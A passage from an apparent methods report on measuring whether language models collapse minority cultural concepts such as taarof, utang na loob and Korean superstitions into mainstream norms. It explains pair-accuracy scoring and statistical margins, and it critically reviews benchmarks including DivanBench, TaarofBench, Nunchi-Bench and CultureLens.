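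A prompt in the local language still needs to name the community. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their study in local languages, the models' estimates matched surveyed differences between societies only modestly better. None of the four models, in either English or Arabic, reproduced the surveyed difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which had used the same Arabic questionnaire.

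The safest course is to test in the language in which insiders judged the cases. If the tester adds another language, bilingual insiders should judge the translated cases again. Any gap between the scores in the two languages is worth reporting. The next section describes the effect of prompting in Persian for taarof.

### Pair accuracy and the patterns behind it

The main score for a set of pairs is pair accuracy:

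pair accuracy = pairs with both cases right ÷ all pairs

In a separating pair, the right answer is yes for one case and no for the other. A model that guesses yes or no with equal probability gets each case right half the time, and both right 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time. If it guesses yes with probability *g*, it gets both right with probability *g*(1 − *g*), which is never more than 25%.

This baseline depends on the number of possible answers. In *NormViz*, Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2026) showed models 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries and had them label each image as culturally significant, inappropriate or neutral. One pair shows a gift plate in Japan, decorated with three fish in one image and four in the other, because the Japanese word for four sounds like the word for death. The best model got 25.3% of the pairs right. With three possible labels for each of the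 two images, random guessing would get about 11% of pairs right, so the best model did poorly but clearly better than chance.

A collapsed model gives the same verdict on both cases of a separating pair, so it always gets one right and one wrong. It scores 50% on single cases, the same as guessing, but 0% on pairs. The table shows the scores for five simple types of model, assuming balanced sets of separating and reverse pairs.

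| Model | Separating pairs, mainstream verdict yes | Separating pairs, mainstream verdict no | Single cases right | Separating pairs right | Reverse pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the minority concept | one yes, one no | one yes, one no | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Collapsed | yes, yes | no, no | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Always says yes | yes, yes | yes, yes | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always says no | no, no | no, no | 50% | 0% | 50% |
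| Guesses | any combination | any combination | 50% | 25% | 25% |

Among separating pairs, only those whose mainstream verdict is no distinguish the collapsed model from one that always answers yes. Reverse pairs need a separate score because a model that never changes its answer still gets half of them right.

Real models mix these patterns, so pair accuracy should be reported with a count of each type of failure. *TwinPast* (2026), a test of video understanding that also uses pairs, records whether a model got both answers right, only one, or neither, whether it gave the same answer twice, and whether an answer was unusable. For nine of the systems, 82% to 89% of the unsolved pairs had identical answers, so most of their failures came from not responding to the changed detail.

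The same can happen with moral cases. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a person who always pays off debts before "buying things for themselves", then changes the ending to "buying food for their children". People's average moral rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from 3.70 to 3.81.

A model can answer a yes-no separating pair in four usable ways: it can get both answers right, get both wrong, give the mainstream verdict twice, or give the opposite of the mainstream verdict twice. Suppose a model gives these answers on 80 pairs.

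| | Both right | Both wrong | Yes twice | No twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 pairs, mainstream verdict yes | 12 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| 40 pairs, mainstream verdict no | 14 | 2 | 6 | 18 |

Its pair accuracy is 26/80, or 32.5%, though it gets 64% of single cases right. It gives the mainstream verdict twice on 24 + 18 = 42 pairs and the opposite verdict twice on 2 + 6 = 8. In a balanced test, a model that always said yes would give equal numbers of each, and so on average would a guesser. The difference between them therefore measures collapse separately from both:

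net collapse = (mainstream verdict twice − opposite verdict twice) ÷ all pairs

Here it is 34/80, or 42.5%. The leaning towards yes is (30 − 20)/80, or 12.5%. This model's main problem is therefore collapse, though it also leans slightly towards yes.

Pairs where the model gets both answers wrong are also worth reading. A model that excuses Ana after a gift and condemns her after a loan is responding to the right detail but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. It may be reading *utang* as a literal debt, which only a loan creates.

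### DivanBench, scored by pairs

DivanBench (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, February 2026) is the published test closest to this design. It covers 81 Persian concepts, including taarof, wedding rituals, omens and taboos such as whistling at night. Each concept has one statement in which people follow the custom and one in which they break it, making 162 statements in all. The violations are meant to be plausible outside Persian culture.

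In one pair, an elderly aunt arrives at a family gathering. Everyone younger stands up in the first version, while in the second they greet her warmly from their seats. The model has to classify each version by whether they acted according to Persian tradition. Either greeting would count as ordinary politeness, so this works much like a separating pair with a mainstream verdict of yes. It isn't strictly minimal, because the first version also describes standing as a "respectful acknowledgment of her presence", which hints at the answer.

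Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. All five versions of their instructions presented the model as an expert on Iranian or Persian culture, so the results can't show what these models do without that cue.

They report how often each model accepted the fitting acts and how often it rejected the violations, but not how often it got both statements of a pair right. Those two figures still set limits on pair accuracy. Gemma3-12B accepted 92% of the fitting acts and rejected 31% of the violations. It can't have got both right on more than 31% of the pairs. It missed the fitting act on 8%, and even if all of those misses fell on pairs where it rejected the violation, 31 − 8 = 23% would remain. In general, if *a* is the share of fitting acts accepted and *r* the share of violations rejected,

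*a* + *r* − 1 ≤ pair accuracy ≤ the smaller of *a* and *r*

with 0 as the lower limit if *a* + *r* − 1 is negative.

The lower limit also measures how well a model tells the two kinds of statement apart, regardless of its leaning. Psychologists call the share of fitting acts accepted the *hit rate* and the share of violations accepted the *false-alarm rate*:

discrimination = hit rate − false-alarm rate = *a* − (1 − *r*) = *a* + *r* − 1

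A model that answers yes 90% of the time, regardless of the statement, has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 90%, so its discrimination is 0. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Accepts fitting acts | Rejects violations | Discrimination | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 63% | 73% | 36 points | 36% to 63% |
| Gemma2-9B | 84% | 43% | 27 points | 27% to 43% |
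| Gemma3-12B | 92% | 31% | 23 points | 23% to 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 48% | 22 points | 22% to 48% |
| Dorna2-8B | 91% | 30% | 21 points | 21% to 30% |
| Qwen2-7B | 84% | 19% | 3 points | 3% to 19% |
| Aya-8B | 57% | 38% | −5 points | 0% to 38% |

Gemma3-12B accepted more of the fitting acts than any other model, but its pair accuracy may be no better than the 25% expected from random yes/no guessing. Qwen2-7B must score below 25%, because it answered yes to almost everything. Llama3.1-8B has the highest pair accuracy, although it accepted far fewer of the fitting acts than most models.

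The new scores also weaken Sakhaeirad and colleagues' conclusion that Persian training damaged the reasoning of Dorna2-8B, which is Llama3.1-8B with further training on Persian text. After that training, acceptance of fitting acts rose by 28 points and rejection of violations fell by 43. Discrimination fell by only 15 points, so most of the change was a shift towards answering yes. With 81 pairs, the margin of error on that fall is roughly 18 points if the two models' errors are independent, so the fall could be due to chance.

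Sakhaeirad and colleagues interpret the high acceptance rates as yes-saying and suggest that Persian cultural keywords trigger approval. But collapse would produce the same answers, since a model that judged the aunt's relatives by ordinary politeness would also accept both greetings. Distinguishing the two explanations would require pairs in which the mainstream verdict is no for both cases, such as a host pressing food on a guest who has already declined.

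The results also call for caution because the authors drafted and reviewed the statements themselves and didn't measure agreement between annotators. They acknowledge that some ambiguity may remain. If many younger Iranians no longer stand up for an aunt, a model that accepts the seated greeting may not be wrong. The published summary also doesn't quite match the results. It gives an average bias (acceptance of fitting acts minus rejection of violations) of 43.3 points, but the seven rows average about 37.6. According to the text, six of the seven models accepted 84% to 92% of the fitting acts, but only four did.

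The rest of DivanBench consists of 100 multiple-choice questions about facts and 53 about situations. The models averaged 76.7% on the facts and 55.4% on the situations, which the authors take as evidence that models know about customs but can't apply them. That may be right, but the two sets also differ in other ways. One situation question asks why a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon, and answering it depends on knowing the fact that Persian tradition classes melon as a "cold" food.

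### How many pairs are enough

A score from a small test is uncertain even if every pair is perfect. If a model has a pair accuracy of *P* on *n* independent pairs, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*P*(1 − *P*)/*n*)

With 80 pairs and a score of 25%, the margin is about 9.5 points either way, so the true figure could plausibly be from 15.5% to 34.5%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. A test of DivanBench's size can distinguish a model that has mastered the test's subject from one that is guessing, but it can't rank models that score 25% and 32%.

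The formula fails at 0%, the score that collapse predicts, because it wrongly gives a margin of zero. A better rule is that a model with no successes on *n* pairs probably has a true success rate below about 3/*n*, or just under 4% for 80 pairs. Ruling out guessing takes far fewer pairs. A model that guesses by coin flip has about a 6% chance of getting none of 10 pairs right, and a 0.3% chance with 20.

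All of this assumes that the pairs are independent. If the tester writes four variants of Ana's story with different names, sums and illnesses, a model that misreads one will probably misread the others. For groups of *m* variants whose results have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of pairs is

effective *n* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

If results for variants of the same story have a correlation of 0.5, 80 pairs made from 20 stories are equivalent to only 32 independent pairs, and the margin of error at 25% grows from 9.5 to 15 points. If the variants always succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be 20 pairs and a margin of 19 points.

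Repeated runs and reworded questions don't add pairs either. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but based his margins of error on at most 18 dilemmas, because the dilemmas were his sample of moral questions. Testers can do the same by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole base stories, with all their variants and runs, and measuring how much the score varies. An extra month is therefore better spent collecting new situations from insiders than rewording Ana's.

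## What published tests have found

Nobody seems to have published a large set of separating pairs for minority moral concepts. Existing moral minimal pairs mostly test ordinary English judgments. Liga and colleagues, for example, started from 73 pairs covering 16 areas of ethics, with contrasts such as lying to save innocent lives and lying to save face. DivanBench comes closer to this design but covers customs rather than moral duties.

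The other evidence comes from tests that have either a minority concept without matched pairs or matched pairs without a minority concept.

### TaarofBench

Gohari Sadr and colleagues built TaarofBench by collecting 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources and writing 100 scenarios. GPT-4 produced variants that kept the topic, setting and expected response, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the whole set. The method as described, with two variants of each original, would give 300 scenarios, not 450. Many scenarios are variants of one another, so the test covers fewer distinct situations than the total number of scenarios suggests.

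About 70% of the scenarios call for taarof, and it would be out of place in the other 30%. In one of these, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who might cause offence by declining.

The five models date from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with extra training on Persian text. Each played one of the two people and replied freely. GPT-4 then read the scenario, the reply and the expected behaviour, and judged whether the reply matched. It agreed with human judgments on 94% of 50 sampled replies, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the large gaps below.

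| | Scenarios that call for taarof | Scenarios where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers (Persian family background) | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models scored much like the non-Iranians in both columns. The non-Iranians presumably relied on their own idea of good manners, so this is the pattern we would expect from collapse. The human figures are rough because each group had only 11 people, each answering 30 scenarios.

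A habit of accepting every offer would produce a similar pattern, since accepting is often wrong in the first column and right in the second. But it can't explain all the failures. The models did worst on compliments and on making requests, where taarof calls for modesty and indirectness. In a grocery scene, a stranger remarks that shops always keep the good stuff high up. She hasn't offered anything, but Llama 3 immediately asks her to help get a jar of saffron down.

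The models did best on gifts. Gohari Sadr and colleagues point out that Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for refusing a gift at first, so the training text probably contains more examples of this custom. A good score on gifts may therefore be weak evidence that a model understands taarof.

### Polite replies that break the norm

Gohari Sadr and colleagues found the most direct evidence of collapse when they judged Llama 3's replies by two standards. Polite Guard, a program that sorts text into four classes of politeness, rated 84.5% of the replies "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% met the taarof norm.

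Overall, 84.5% of replies were polite, but only 41.7% followed the norm. If both percentages cover the same replies, at least 42.8% of replies were polite but broke the norm, which is at least 73% of all the replies that broke it. For example, when a coworker offered to share his lunch, Llama 3's reply was an enthusiastic acceptance, with thanks and a question about what he had.

The 41.7% covers only the scenarios that call for taarof, but the 84.5% may cover all 450. If it does, the least favourable assumption for the finding is that every reply in the other 30% of scenarios was polite. About 78% of the replies in the taarof scenarios would then have been polite, and at least 36% would have been both polite and wrong, so the finding would still hold, but with a smaller gap.

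Other weaknesses matter more. Polite Guard rates wording, whereas collapse concerns the verdict on an act. A warmly worded reply can accept something that a polite English speaker would have declined. The two kinds of scenario also aren't matched pairs. They differ in the place, the people and the offer, so it is unclear from a failure which detail the model ignored. Because these were free replies, Llama 3 might have accepted the lunch but still called that a breach of taarof if asked.

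TaarofBench includes 110 matched pairs of scenarios that differ only in a person's gender. The expected response is the same in both versions, so a model that follows taarof should do equally well on both. GPT-4o met the norm in 43.6% of the scenarios when the other person was a woman and 30.9% when the other person was a man. Claude 3.5 Haiku met it in 46.4% and 32.7%, respectively.

The replies suggest why. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but its stated reason was that the man customarily covers the meal. These pairs work rather like reverse pairs, with chivalry as the counterpart, because gender matters to chivalry but not to taarof in these scenarios. So some of the models' correct replies were probably correct by accident. But Iranians may also use more taarof with women, as Gohari Sadr and colleagues note, so part of the difference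 could reflect real usage.

### Persian prompts and extra training

Translating the scenarios into Persian raised every model's score. On scenarios that call for taarof, DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2. The two small models gained less: Llama 3 gained 12.8 points and Dorna 11.0. *TARAZ* (2026), a later benchmark of short-answer questions about Persian culture, cites these gains as evidence that models do better when the language of a question matches its culture.

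Mentioning Iran had much less effect. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues removed the country from the English prompts, the three larger models scored about the same, while Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna lost 4.5. The larger models had evidently learned something about taarof, but the words "in Iran" didn't lead them to use it.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach taarof to Llama 3. They trained it on 345 scenarios and tested it on the other 105, keeping all variants of a scenario in the same set so that the model couldn't succeed by memorizing a near-copy.

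| | Scenarios that call for taarof | Scenarios where taarof is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| Training on example replies | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| Training on better and worse replies to the same scenario | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt, without training, raised the first score to 57.6%, almost as much as training on example replies did.

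The second column rose from 63.0% to 70.4%, whereas it would have fallen if training had merely taught the model to decline everything. Judging by the percentages, though, that column covers only 27 scenarios, so the increase amounts to two more correct replies.

Individual replies leave more room for doubt. After training, Llama 3 correctly insisted on paying for a friend's popcorn at a cinema, but gave as its reason "You're a guest in our home". It had apparently learned a formula and applied it regardless of the setting. It still failed on less obvious rules, such as letting a grandfather be the first to give his opinion about a family holiday.

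Nobody appears to have published TaarofBench scores for models released in 2026. The 2024 scores may not hold for current systems, especially since a dozen examples were enough to change them so much.

### Korean superstitions

In *Nunchi-Bench*, Kim and Lee (2025) tested whether models that know a cultural fact also use it when giving advice. They quizzed 33 Koreans in their twenties and chose 31 Korean superstitions that most of them could complete. One is that eating seaweed soup on the day of an exam brings failure, because seaweed is slippery.

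They asked about the superstitions in three ways.

- Multiple-choice questions test the fact itself.
- Trap questions ask for advice and supply an innocent reason to break the taboo. A roommate is stressed about her exams and loves seaweed soup, so would it be okay to make her some on the day?
- Interpretation questions describe a puzzling reaction and ask for the reason, as when a fan refuses an autograph in red ink.

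For the last two kinds, a reply earned two points for correctly explaining the superstition, one for mentioning cultural differences in general, and none for doing neither. It lost a point for wrong or irrelevant information. GPT-4 Turbo scored the replies, and its scores matched people's on up to 90% of the trap questions.

The table shows the results for four of the twelve models, all from 2024 or earlier. With 92 trap questions, the highest possible trap score is 184.

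| | Facts, in English (of 31) | Trap, English, no culture named | Trap, English, Korean named | Trap, Korean, no culture named | Trap, Korean, Korean named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30 | 22 | 92 | 48 | 63 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 25 | 16 | 93 | 48 | 67 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 21 | 0 | 20 | 48 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 1 | 26 | −11 | −4 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered almost every question about the superstitions but earned only half the points for advice, even when the roommate in the question was Korean. Most of the twelve models correctly answered that Koreans traditionally regard apples eaten in the evening as poison, but all twelve failed the trap questions about serving apples to relatives at night.

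Recommending the soup is reasonable advice if nothing in the question suggests that the roommate is Korean, so the scores with no culture named are not evidence of a failure. The useful comparison is between the two English columns. Gemini's score rises from 22 to 92 when "my roommate" becomes "my Korean roommate", and a fixed habit of saying yes can't explain that change.

The scoring rewards a model for mentioning the superstition, which it could do just by reacting to the words "Korean" and "seaweed soup" together. A second case, with the same Korean roommate and the same soup but no exam, would show whether the exam affected the model's answer.

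Most models improved more when the prompt named the culture than when it was written in Korean, whereas the larger models on TaarofBench improved more when prompted in Persian. HyperCLOVA X, which its developers trained mainly on Korean, was an exception. One possible reason for the contrast is that a superstition is a fact a model can retrieve once the prompt identifies the country, while taarof is a way of speaking that appears constantly in Persian text. The two tests also used different models and scoring methods, which may explain the contrast instead.

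Gemini did better on interpretation, scoring 184 of 248 possible points in English when the question named Koreans. An interpretation question reveals that something has gone wrong, but a trap question doesn't and a person seeking advice usually won't.

### Duties to family and friends

Superstitions differ from concepts such as xiao because they are not duties. Two studies from 2026 come closer to such concepts because they change only the relationship between the people in a moral dilemma, but neither tests a minority concept.

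Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. In one, a criminal gang holds hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family". Other versions add vivid suffering or spell out the good that breaking the rule would do. The researchers collected 60 answers to each version and calculated

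shift = chance of breaking the rule in the changed version − chance in the original

They put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any dilemma.

| What changed | People | Models anyone can download | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer relationship | 0.122 | 0.048 | 0.063 |
| Vivid suffering | 0.105 | 0.058 | 0.077 |
| Benefits spelled out | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.091 |

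A closer relationship affected people's answers more than either of the other changes did. For both groups of models, the stated benefits had the largest effect. On average, the relationship affected people's answers about twice as much as the models' answers.

That ratio is uncertain. The 95% interval for people's shift runs from 0.05 to 0.19, so its lower end is close to the models' averages. The models' averages also come from 108 dilemmas and the people's from 20. Model size seems to matter too. Models with more than 100 billion parameters shifted by 0.107, nearly as much as people, though this group appears to consist of only two DeepSeek models. The finding that different things shift people and models most is probably more reliable than the difference in how much they shift.

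An average can also hide disagreement about which cases deserve an exception. Sauter and Schirmer tested whether closeness affected each model most in the same dilemmas where it affected people most. Across the 22 models, the correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.47, with 0.03 for GPT-5.1 and 0.09 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and only one model's did. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before answering slightly reduced its response to relationships.

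The people in this survey do not represent insiders well. Most (86%) had a European cultural background, and all were told to go with their gut feeling. People who grew up with a strong duty to kin might well shift their answers by a different amount or on different dilemmas.

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests a modern version of the stolen sheep dilemma, in which someone who witnesses a crime must decide whether to report it. The crimes ranged from trivial to serious, such as padding an expense claim by $20 or a budget by $20,000, and the culprits ranged from strangers to family members. Six models answered three questions about each case: whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether the model itself would.

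The models answered that reporting is right at a median rate above 90%, and closeness to the offender made little difference. They predicted that people would report much less often, and the predicted rate fell sharply for friends and family. When a best friend had burgled a house, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting him was right but predicted that people wouldn't do it because of loyalty. The models' own decisions followed their answers about what is right.

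These models could thus describe the pull of loyalty but gave it little weight in their verdicts. The study can't show that people would give it more weight, because its only human answers come from a pilot in which four annotators judged 80 of the cases.

This is another reason the question about Wei should name xiao. A model asked only whether he should tell the neighbour about his father may say yes because it favours reporting crimes in general, not because it has confused xiao with respect. The study can't test xiao itself, because its "family" level groups parents with siblings and children.

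### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The largest recent comparison is about customs rather than duties, but it includes models from 2026. Eriksson and colleagues used a survey in which 25,422 people rated the appropriateness of 15 behaviours, such as talking, flirting and reading a newspaper, in each of 10 situations. They then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating for each behaviour in each situation.

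The researchers measured two kinds of error. The first concerns the size of the differences between societies:

compression = spread of the model's estimates across societies ÷ spread of the survey averages

A model that gave every society the same rating would score 0, and one that got the size of the differences right would score 1. The four models scored between 0.43 and 0.49, so the differences they showed between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey. But within a single society, their ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so they were not simply avoiding extreme numbers.

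The second measure is the correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey averages, which shows how well the estimates distinguish societies that are stricter about a given behaviour from those that are less strict. It averaged only 0.23 to 0.33.

Low compression scores can come from poor information as well as from collapse into one default set of norms. A forecaster who knows little about a society does best by guessing close to the overall average. If the forecaster's information correlates with the truth at *r*, the estimates with the smallest squared error have *r* times the true spread. For GPT-5, *r* averaged 0.27 and compression was 0.49, so by this rough calculation its estimates varied more than its knowledge justified. The weak correlation is more worrying than the compression, and it points to ignorance at least as much as to collapse.

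The models were generally best at identifying differences between societies in behaviour that people consider vulgar. They did better on kissing and flirting, for example, than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about differences in vulgar behaviour. If so, a benchmark full of conspicuous taboos will overestimate how well a model handles obligations that people rarely spell out.

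In a smaller run with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, asking in local languages removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in spread and raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12. The researchers then tested each of four societies in each of four languages to check whether the additional differences were real. The additional differences matched the survey better than the English answers did in two models but not in the other two.

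The survey's samples weren't nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 specifically about students, its answers correlated only 0.30 with the students' ratings, so a mismatch between students and the wider population doesn't explain much of the gap between GPT-5 and the survey.

The models' default norms resembled the norms they attributed to the United States, but differed somewhat from those of surveyed Americans. When the researchers ranked the 90 societies by how closely their surveyed norms matched each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. A tester who wants to know a model's default norms should therefore measure them directly instead of assuming that they match American opinion.

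### How much of this is collapse

The evidence that models collapse a minority concept into its mainstream near-synonym is strongest for taarof. In English, a group of 2024 models usually did what ordinary politeness allows. Ignorance of taarof explains the results poorly, because translating a scenario into Persian nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's score without adding any explanation of taarof. A habit of accepting offers explains some failures but not the blunt requests.

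Yes-saying is harder to rule out in the trap questions about Korean superstitions, because the mainstream answer to every one is yes. A failure there is as ambiguous as it was in DivanBench. In the dilemmas about family, a model might understand a duty to kin but reject it because of a general preference for following rules.

Taarof is also mainly etiquette. A breach embarrasses people, and the correct reply often follows a recognisable formula that a model can learn from a few examples. Utang na loob has no such formula, since whether Ana may turn Ramon's daughter away depends on what happened years earlier. No published test has examined whether models can apply that kind of duty.

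## What a failed pair and a passed pair show

Suppose a model excuses Ana both when Ramon's money was a gift and when it was a loan, and makes the same kind of mistake on most other separating pairs. If the pairs are balanced, a tendency to answer yes can't explain this. The model has given the verdicts of gratitude where the question was about utang na loob, which is collapse by definition. But the definition covers only the verdicts, which could have several causes, and a developer who wants to fix the model needs to know which cause is responsible.

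### Five explanations of a failure

The table lists five explanations and the result that each one predicts when the tester asks again in a different way.

| Explanation | Pair in the local language, or with more local setting | Rule stated in the prompt | "What does utang na loob call for?", then "What should Ana do?" | New insiders judge the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the concept | Still wrong | Right only where the rule settles the case | Gratitude's answer to both | They confirm the key |
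| It has the concept, but the prompt doesn't call it up | Right | Right, even where the rule doesn't settle the case | Gratitude's answer to both | They confirm the key |
| It doesn't know a local custom | Usually still wrong | Right on nearly all cases | Gratitude's answer to both | They confirm the key |
| It knows the verdict but doesn't endorse it | Little change | Little change | Insiders' answer, then gratitude's | They confirm the key |
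| The item is faulty | No clear pattern | No clear pattern | No clear pattern | They split or reject the key |

It makes sense to start with new insiders, because the other results are of little use if the answer key is wrong. The key may be wrong if several unrelated models fail a pair and give the same sensible reason. If that reason is that two months is a long time to host a stranger, the story should probably say that Ana knows Ramon's daughter well.

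The next easiest check is whether the model identifies the demand correctly but rejects it. People often report a standard that they don't share. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (1979) gave the example of a meat eater who tells a vegetarian friend "You should not eat this dish" because it contains meat. The speaker applies the friend's standard correctly without accepting it. A model could likewise answer that utang na loob calls on Ana to take the daughter in, but that she is free to refuse. That answer is right about utang na loob, so it should not be scored as collapse. The model should be asked what utang na loob calls for and whether Ana is free to refuse in separate sessions.

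A model may also soften its description of a duty that it treats as too demanding, for instance by answering that utang na loob "encourages" Ana to help. To check for this, the tester can ask about a burdensome duty that the model can certainly describe, such as a promise that is expensive to keep. If the model states plainly what the promise requires but hedges about utang na loob, a general tendency to soften harsh demands doesn't explain the hedging.

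An unknown custom is a simpler problem, because a one-sentence instruction should fix most of the cases that depend on the custom. If the instruction fixes only the cases it describes, the model is probably missing more than the custom.

### Whether the prompt calls the concept up

Models often fail to apply cultural information they can recall. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. One is giving a Chinese man a green hat, which implies that his wife is unfaithful. The paper tests models on each taboo directly, with yes-no questions, and indirectly, with requests for ordinary advice that would lead a model to break the taboo if it didn't take the taboo into account.

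They sorted the taboos by both results for two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. Depending on the model and the language, the model recognised the taboo and broke it anyway in 48.5% to 75.9% of cases. It broke a taboo without recognising it in only 1.6% to 4.9% of cases. At face value, ignorance explains very few of the failures.

The count of recognised taboos is probably too high, though. In English, GPT-4o-mini is counted as recognising about 95% of the taboos, but it answered only 76% of the individual yes-no questions correctly. Each taboo had more than three questions on average, so one correct answer may have been enough for a taboo to count as recognised, and guessing gives a correct answer half the time.

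A small change to the prompt can bring out local knowledge. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered orange, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answered green when they asked about pumpkins in Japan. They also tested seven models on questions about names, cities and customs in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, as well as English. Most models did at least 10 percentage points better on English prompts that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" than on prompts in the local language that named no country.

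Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, removed much of that gap, so naming Batangas in Ana's story may have a large effect by itself. Veselovsky and colleagues also found that, in open-ended writing, naming the country made stories more alike and more stereotyped. A model that starts condemning Ana once the prompt mentions Batangas may have retrieved a stereotype about Filipino families, which the loan case would reveal.

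Prompting in the local language is the other obvious way to elicit a concept, and Persian prompts helped on taarof. But a model that does no better in Tagalog may still have the concept. It may understand Tagalog less well than English, which can cancel out the benefit of switching.

The tester can separate them by also asking about ordinary moral cases in both languages. Suppose a model gets 40% of the utang na loob pairs right in both English and Tagalog. On pairs about promises and theft, it gets 90% right in English and 75% in Tagalog. Its odds of a right answer on these ordinary pairs fall from 9:1 in English to 3:1 in Tagalog, so its weaker Tagalog divides the odds by three. The odds on the utang na loob pairs don't fall, so something about Tagalog must have made up for that factor of three, most likely better access to the concept.

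Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, made this comparison for about 80 models and 13 languages. They measured ability on a scale of log-odds, which turns the ratios into subtractions:

gap = ability in the local language − ability in English

local-language advantage = gap on questions about local culture − gap on general questions

Models did worse in the local language on general questions, with an average gap of −0.79. But the local-language advantage, which is the gap on local questions minus the gap on general ones, was positive in 98% of model-language combinations. For Telugu and Nepali, the gap was −1.22 on general questions and −0.27 on local ones. That is an advantage of 0.95, which multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.6.

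Translation may account for part of this advantage. The general questions were written in English and translated into the other languages, while the local questions were written in those languages and translated into English. If translation makes a question harder, it lowers the local-language score on general questions and the English score on local ones, and both errors inflate the advantage. Native speakers checked the English translations, which limits the problem for the local questions. The questions were also multiple-choice and came largely from exams, so the results may not apply to moral judgment.

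Models' moral judgments change with the language of the prompt, but not necessarily towards those of its native speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025, since revised to include models from 2026) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. One of its four collections contains dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged. The models matched the native judgments best in English, scoring 0.75 out of 1, followed by 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

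The Hindi score is suspiciously low. On a yes-no task with evenly split answers, a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.33 by this measure. The Hindi result may therefore reflect a tendency to repeat one answer, or replies that the scoring couldn't use, as much as any moral view.

Farid and colleagues also analysed how the best-performing model, Qwen 3.5 27B, explained its decisions. Utilitarian reasoning, which judges acts by their consequences, was most prominent in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duties was. Switching languages changed the verdicts more than the style of reasoning. This finding is tentative because a second model classified the explanations and one expert checked 40 of them. It is consistent with Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), who compared one model's moral evaluations with international values surveys and found that the evaluations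 varied with the language but didn't preserve the real differences between countries.

A different answer in Tagalog suggests that the model already had the concept only if the model now gives insiders' verdicts on both halves of the separating pairs and also gets the reverse pairs right.

### Telling the model the rule

If more local context doesn't help, the tester can state the rule, but the results are easy to misread. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) shows this with CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. A language model wrote the scenarios from the country profiles on the Cultural Atlas, a reference site. In one scenario, a guest hands a wrapped present to the host of a birthday party, and the question is what the host should do with it. According to the profile for Indonesia, people there don't open gifts straight away.

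The researchers kept each scenario the same and varied the information given with it, which could be the country's name, the true norm ("Gifts are not opened immediately upon receiving") or a contradictory norm ("Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving"). The model then chose between two actions, and the researchers counted the one that fit the true norm as correct.

| Information in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
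|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario only | 69.9% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Country | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| True norm | 85.6% | 97.8% | 95.3% |
| Country and true norm | 93.4% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Country and contradictory norm | 36.0% | 29.1% | 44.0% |

The models got at least 70% of cases right without being told the country, presumably because many local norms agree with mainstream manners. The two-option format also inflated their scores. When the models had to write their own advice given only the country, 58.2% to 74.5% of their answers fitted the norm.

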